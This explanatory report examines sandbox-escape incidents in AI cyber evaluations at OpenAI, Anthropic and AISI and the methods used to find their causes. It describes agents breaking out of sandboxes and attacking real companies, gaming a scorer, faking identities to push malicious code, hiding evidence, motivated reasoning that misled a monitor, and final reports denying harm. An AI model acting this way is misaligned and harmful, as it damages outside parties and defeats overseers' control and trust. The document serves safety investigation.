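| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, the main victim | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security staff |
| Harm found | Stolen credentials, private code and some private data | Break-ins at several organisations, with data copied and some deleted | None confirmed; the serious attempts failed |

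### A closed network with one shared server

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to get the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because the agents needed ordinary software packages, every sandbox could connect to Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet.

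Agents had begun to misuse the server during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried and failed to use the server to reach online files it needed but couldn't open. On 12 May, another left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

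On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, OpenAI's responders traced a monitoring alert to that run and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued until the agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July.

OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker had known about.

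OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the message board was. If they had kept the tests paused until they understood it, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened that month. By the but-for test, the decision to restart the tests was also a cause, along with the agents' choices and the flaws in the server.

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and agents inferred that it might hold material about their tests. They found login credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly, and combined these with weaknesses in how its servers handled uploaded data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server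 process to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. The files the agents had left behind included credentials that Hugging Face recognised as stolen.

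### What the OpenAI agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the rebuilt server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

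OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another as well as from the internet, and both kinds of isolation failed. Contact between sandboxes may have mattered as much as contact with the outside world. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had posted a working version, hundreds could use it within hours. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with a very long time.

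Most of the agents on the board had tasks that they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board, which may explain part of the gap, because an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

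Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without attacking their targets. But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they obtained each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

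OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. If Wijk and colleagues are right, though, hiding the answers better would have removed only part of the motive.

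The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get access. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

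These findings have unusual limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' sessions, many of them millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound because they depend little on a model's judgement, but the figures on motives are less certain.

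### A network left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

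All three incidents took place in test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run such tests. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude didn't have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and it used only basic techniques against its targets, such as guessing weak passwords. The models ran without classifiers but had their normal safety training.

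The three cases went differently once the model saw signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't make progress against a fictional company, then found a real one with almost the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
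- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated. Part of its evidence was that the computers' clocks said 2026.
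- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Later it noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real and ended the attack.

The first review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found these in August while assembling records for METR, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth incident, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in Irregular's environment. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and seven more attempts also failed. It then got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

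The same disclosure revealed that the model in the Opus 4.7 case had also deleted records. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and reported no other incident as serious as these four.

The incidents went unnoticed for a surprisingly long time. The earliest of the first three happened in April, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected anything. An agent that breaks through a closed boundary leaves signs, such as OpenAI's overloaded server, but traffic through an open connection that nobody knows about doesn't stand out, so somebody has to read the records to find it. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had mostly reviewed only samples afterwards.

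### A network open on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

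Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had set up.

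The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's general security monitoring, which did not follow the test itself, detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The detection was partly luck, because the monitoring flagged the traffic when the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, which AISI allowed, it might well have continued for longer.

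AISI's 10 runs in 122 (about 8%) and Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that an intentionally open network is thousands of times more dangerous. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a huge variety of tests, while AISI counted attempts, nearly all of which failed, on two versions of a hard challenge. The models also differed.

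### Competing explanations

OpenAI concluded that its security barriers had depended too much on one another, so that a flaw in a supporting server opened a way past the rest. On alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task.

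OpenAI's account of how the model came to behave this way makes it hard to separate the two kinds of lesson. Some training tasks couldn't be completed as intended because a tool was broken or missing. An agent could still earn a reward by breaking into the surrounding system to get round the problem, and training then made such behaviour more likely. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a certain timestamp but had no function for setting it, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model.

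The July agents had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. OpenAI closed that route on 6 July, but by then the model had probably learned from this weakness in the connections to look for a route, and closing the route could not undo that tendency.

The software around the model also affected its decisions. In its own preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product's standing instructions and harness could cut the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate under the plainer prompts used for research.

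In its July post, Anthropic called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief that came largely from the prompt. Nothing showed a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest model involved stopped when it understood that it was on a real system.

This fits the internal research model reasonably well, but it never fit the other two cases comfortably. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, so it did not falsely believe the target was simulated. Mythos 5 had considered that its target might be real and rejected the idea on thin evidence. The July post itself said that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned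 with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

AISI named a wider set of causes: the agent's persistence, a task that was hard and sometimes badly specified, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's longer technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

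AISI also published the exact prompt. After reading it, Schneier wrote in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. One of his readers pointed out that the prompt urged the agent not to give up if its first approach failed. On this reading, the fault lies mainly in what people asked the models to do.

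Schneier is right about the prompt, but other rules applied. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, and a human security tester would know without being told not to invent people to slip malicious code into a stranger's project. An agent that needs every such limit spelled out is itself defective. The genie comparison fits OpenAI's case even less well, because the instructions there named the only permitted method and the agents discussed at length how to get around it.

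Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", treating the institute as the attacker and the agent as its tool. This assigns responsibility fairly, since AISI chose the test and the agent's access. It also had some warning, because its runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI accepts that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

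The evidence doesn't support the idea that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. A company staging a stunt would be unlikely to disclose that its own staff had noticed a misbehaving test and let it run.

So far only the OpenAI case has independent findings. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to Anthropic's records and staff. AISI was still settling the scope of a similar review when it published its report.

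### Changes to the models and to their surroundings

All three organisations first changed the systems around the models. On 20 July, the day it made the connection with Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from the package server. Retraining a model takes much longer, just as updating the hacked Jeeps took much longer than Sprint's repair to its network.

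| | Changes to the model | Changes to its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives; is adding training against unauthorised access and rewards that discourage cheating | Removed the package server from the research sandboxes; is adding stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network barriers, and monitoring of agents' reasoning during training and tests |
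| Anthropic | Paused riskier training environments for several weeks; is repairing or removing those that reward cheating | Added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the run; moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes; set rules for outside testers |
| AISI | None, because it doesn't train the models | Is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task is solvable as intended |

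AISI named the agent's persistence as a cause but can only contain it.

Some of the most useful changes are to the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a model that believes the false claim may conclude that everything it can reach is part of the simulation.

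The work on training is slower and less certain. Anthropic began this work before it knew of any of the incidents. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding cheating. It suspects that faults it missed contributed to the incidents.

Both companies are relying heavily on monitoring. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert did reach OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

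An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic later ran one type of monitor on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor missed the attack because Claude's reasoning convinced it that the targets were simulated.

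## How can investigators tell which cause mattered?

Claude's written reasoning misled Anthropic's staff as well as its monitor. In July, the staff relied on Claude's references to a simulation when they explained the incidents as mainly operational failures. In September, Anthropic also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

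The two explanations call for different repairs. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it mistook them for a simulation, an accurate prompt and a closed network would fix most of the problem. If it would have attacked anyway, the model needs fixing too. Its written reasoning can't show which explanation is right, because it could look the same in both cases. Investigators have to apply the but-for test to a recorded session by changing something and seeing whether the model's actions change.

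### Four ways to examine a recorded session

Anthropic's researchers mainly read the models' reasoning, the text a model writes between its actions. The reasoning shows how the model explained each step, but models don't always write down everything that affects what they do.

The researchers also cut off records of the sessions at chosen actions, inserted a question from a person, such as whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and collected the answers. The answers depended on the wording of the question. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

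Resampling means running a model again from a chosen point in a recorded session, often with one detail changed. For example, researchers might add signs of a genuine security certificate to the last tool output and count how often the model still attacks. In longer reruns, another Claude model invents the tool outputs, which may not be realistic. The original model's context also still includes its earlier actions, so it may continue partly because it has already started.

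The researchers also inspected the numbers that the network computes as it produces each word. One tool turns these numbers into a paragraph of plain language, which can contain invented details. Another measures how closely they resemble the numbers the network usually computes before a given word, such as "probably", but it produces only scores for single words.

Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable, since the July mistake came from trusting the reasoning. Resampling seems to be better evidence of what would have prevented an attack, because it measures the model's actions and doesn't depend on honest reports from the model.

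However, Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the outputs, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns in one experiment and went ahead in about 77% in another. The experiments covered different numbers of turns and counted different things, so neither figure is the true rate.

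### Evidence that changed Mythos 5's words but not its actions

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. They took the session in which it had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but in the original session the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

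This comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original was working on a task. That could explain the 27% of cases in which the original didn't mention the matter, but not the 72% in which it described the output as part of the simulation.

The model's answers also changed during the session. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400, although it had seen more evidence of the real internet by then.

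Pressing the model for an explanation didn't help much. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

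Resampling gave the most direct test of the July explanation. The researchers reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them, and adding signs of a simulation didn't change that rate much either. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, that much added doubt should have made it less frequent.

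When a blunter line of tool output said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, no rerun uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. So evidence that its targets were real did affect Mythos 5's behavior, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop. That standard is far too high for an action that could harm strangers.

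The timing of an instruction also mattered. The researchers inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, then varied how many turns the model took between that message and the point they tested.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. A single line at the top of a prompt can't do much to counter momentum in a session of nearly 1,900 actions, like this one. Software that repeats the limits before risky actions might work better.

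Inspecting the model's internal activity added little. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the plain-language tool described the model's internal activity as recognising something real. Anthropic calls such results inconclusive on their own. When the tool described the model as "building a justification for continuing", the model was writing an argument, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

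### The maintainer on GitHub

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. When a session becomes too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the model submitted its code, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

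With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack, or at least the preparations for it, in all 25 reruns. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a clear statement stopped the model. However, Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, directly before the decision, while AISI put its additions in a long summary and then let the session run for up to 50 turns. The momentum effect would explain the different results, though the two experiments also used different incidents.

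The wording of the question also affected AISI's results. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, then attacked anyway when they resumed the task. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common one was about a file in the project that gave instructions to an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took it as a sign that the exercise's designers had staged the project, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers found no comparably bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. Models that were merely confused should make mistakes in both directions, so this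 is good evidence that the need to finish the task was shaping their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but say they have only indirect evidence of where it came from.

### What stopped the other models

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. The researchers tested both beliefs by resampling.

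| Change to the session | Reruns with any action against the company | Reruns with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model had already accepted that it was. The model's mistaken belief about permission was therefore a but-for cause of much of the attack. The mistake was also careless, since the model's reasoning in the reruns raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

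Anthropic's internal research model had looked like the reassuring case because it ended its attack after recognising a real company. But when the researchers reran the session from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. A model with many chances to stop might still stop eventually, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's decisions were independent enough for that.

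A small change to the instructions would probably have prevented this incident. The exercise automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. In reruns, the researchers gave the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time, within four turns of finding the target gone. The poorly designed exercise was therefore a cause, along with the open network and the model's persistence.

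### Different models in the same surroundings

All these experiments change the evidence or instructions a model receives, but researchers can also keep the situation the same and change the model. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders.

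| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not included | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not included | 7% |

Mythos 5 had a far higher rate than the other Claude models in both tests, so the choice of model clearly matters. The absolute rates were much less consistent between the tests. AISI counted a narrower kind of harm, and in both tests another AI model simulated the environment and adapted to what the tested model did. Anthropic's test was designed to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised its rates.

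A model that is safer in one situation may not be safer in another. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 session with Opus 5 at the moment of commitment, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost never declined at the decisive point in the research model's session. A separate test used coding tasks that no model could finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, although Sonnet 4.6 had caused severe harm in only 27% of the hacking exercises.

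Newer models may also do better partly because they recognise the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

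Low rates can also have different causes. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly about scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's was mainly about practical obstacles. If those obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5's rate could rise without any change to the model.

AISI's original incident allows a comparison between models on the real internet. According to AISI, 43 of the 122 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions, and only one of these used Sol, so the other nine used Mythos 5. The rates were therefore 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. If the ten had been spread at random across these 78 runs, the chance of Sol having one or none would be less than 2%.

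But the runs weren't independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that, according to OpenAI, one of Sol's two actions was using a GitHub token left by another AI agent. Some of Mythos 5's nine runs may likewise have resulted from an earlier one. AISI also used two different test networks and gave some agents a faulty prompt, so investigators would need to know which models got which network and prompt to compare them fairly. The real-world figures support the same conclusion as the simulations, but they are weaker evidence than 78 independent runs would be.

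### Changing the training

One suspected cause of the model's behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward without doing the task as intended. To test this, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit this way. It then put the model through simulated cyberattack scenarios and compared it with the version from before this training.

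The retrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the earlier version nor the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit its rewards attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked.

The experiment shows that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, because concentrated training on 80 bad environments is very different from an ordinary training run that includes some bad ones. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's training, but they fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training went on. Anthropic doesn't consider cheating in training the sole cause of the incidents.

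A second experiment comes closer to what happened. Anthropic trained another branch from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training, with more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it only if it accepts that a task is blocked. This branch averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

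Anthropic had tried early exercises of this kind during the original training but left them out of the released version. It suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. It now calls the removal a mistake. So what looks like a model's bad decision is partly the result of a product decision by people, just as an excessive permission is.

### Rebuilding an incident without the blamed cause

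Most investigators can't retrain a model, and many don't even have the original session. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tried to test public reports of agent failures without either. They rebuilt each reported situation offline, together with a control that lacked only the cause that the report blamed. For the deletion at Replit, the agent's software tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. The effect of the blamed cause is then

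P(harm | cause present) − P(harm | cause removed).

Across 108 rebuilt situations, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause present, and in at most 1% without it. Positive results show that the suspected cause can produce the harm in current models, but they can't show that it did so in the original incident, which usually involved a different model and an unpublished conversation.

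Wang and colleagues also cut off 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again, with one edit at a time. They counted an edit as revealing a cause only if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The neutral note was a sensible control because any inserted text might change a model's behavior. At least one edit passed the test in 118 sessions. Two or more passed in 62 of those, so looking for a single cause there would have been a mistake.

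Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt situations account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the models for only 2%. These percentages don't directly show which cause mattered, because they depend on which situations and models the researchers chose to compare. The situations included 18 in which all five models caused harm and 51 in which none did, while the five models were all current and mostly behaved alike. When the researchers tried older or weaker models on those 51 situations, the harm occurred in 23 of them with no other change. Including such models in the main comparison, or a pair as different as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, would have raised the models' share of the variation.

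### Why the reductions aren't shares of blame

Even perfect experiments would not show how much of the harm to attribute to each cause. In Anthropic's replication, about 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and 30% of runs with a newer model were harmful, both on a simulated open internet. Suppose closing the network would reduce both figures to zero.

| | Network open | Network closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 0% (assumed) |
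| Newer model | 30% | 0% (assumed) |

Starting from Mythos 5 on an open network, closing the network removes 80 percentage points of harm and changing the model removes 50. As with the email assistant's settings, the total of 130 points is more than there was to remove, because it includes 50 of the points twice. Those 50 occur only when Mythos 5 is on the open network, so either change removes them. The other 30 occur only on the open network, but with either model.

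The order of the changes also affects the answer. Changing the model first removes 50 points, and closing the network then removes the remaining 30. Closing the network first removes all 80, so the new model removes nothing. An investigator could honestly report the model's contribution as either 50 points or zero.

Averaging over the two orders gives 25 points for the model and 55 for the network, which add up to 80. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It can split a bill fairly, but when it is applied to causes, the result depends on how the investigator lists them. Suppose the internet was reachable only because two separate barriers were both open. There are now three possible changes, and changing the model makes a difference only if it comes first, as it does in a third of the possible orders. The model's average contribution falls from 25 points to about 17, although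 the incident is the same.

The zeros are also an assumption. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened on an isolated network, which is plausible because its models never had to break through a barrier. But OpenAI's agents got out of a closed network.

Suppose Mythos 5 escapes a closed network in 5% of runs and the newer model in 1%, and harm then follows at the same rates as before. Harm would occur in 4% of runs with Mythos 5 (0.05 × 80%) and 0.3% with the newer model (0.01 × 30%). Closing the network is still the bigger improvement, but Mythos 5 now causes harm in a closed network about 13 times as often as the newer model, whereas the table showed no difference. These escape rates are invented, but it is realistic for them to differ between models. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in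 none.

Reporting the reductions is still useful, as long as each comes with its starting point. A company can decide what to do from a finding like "with this model, closing the network would have prevented nearly all of the harm," but not from a claim like "the network was 60% to blame," which no experiment could confirm.

### The records an investigator needs

These methods depend on records that companies often don't keep or publish. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce 12 of their 108 cases with any model. In several of these, including a version of the Kiro deletion at Amazon, the public reports described the harmful command but little of the session before it. An investigator who wants to separate a model's decisions from its connections would need at least the following:

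- The complete session, in order, with the standing instructions, the model's reasoning, every tool call and output, and any summaries that the software made along the way. Without these, nobody can restart the session at the right point.
- The exact model version, its settings and a note of which safeguards were off. The developer also has to keep that version available, because a substitute may behave quite differently at the same point, as Opus 5 did in the Mythos 5 session.
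- The permissions and network routes as they really were, alongside the ones that people intended. In Anthropic's incidents, the error lay in the difference between the two.
- The state of the affected systems afterwards. An agent's own report is a poor substitute. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the final message from agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.
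- Failed and blocked attempts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that incident reports leave these out. An agent that got through on its second attempt suggests a weak barrier, while one that needed two thousand attempts suggests a very persistent model.
- The order of the runs and anything that earlier agents left behind, so that investigators can tell ten separate failures from one failure that spread.
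- Alerts, approvals and decisions by staff, such as the decision at OpenAI to let a suspicious test continue.
- Training records, which only the developer has. AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but it can't test this without them.

Investigators should have access to the model's reasoning in a form they can separate from the rest of the record. Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers hid the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results.

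Complete records also contain victims' passwords and private data, so companies can't simply publish them. For the GitHub incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organization read the unredacted sessions and gave a larger group redacted copies. Anthropic has published the record of Mythos 5's PyPI session, which lets outsiders check the company's interpretation. To repeat the resampling, they would also need access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts.
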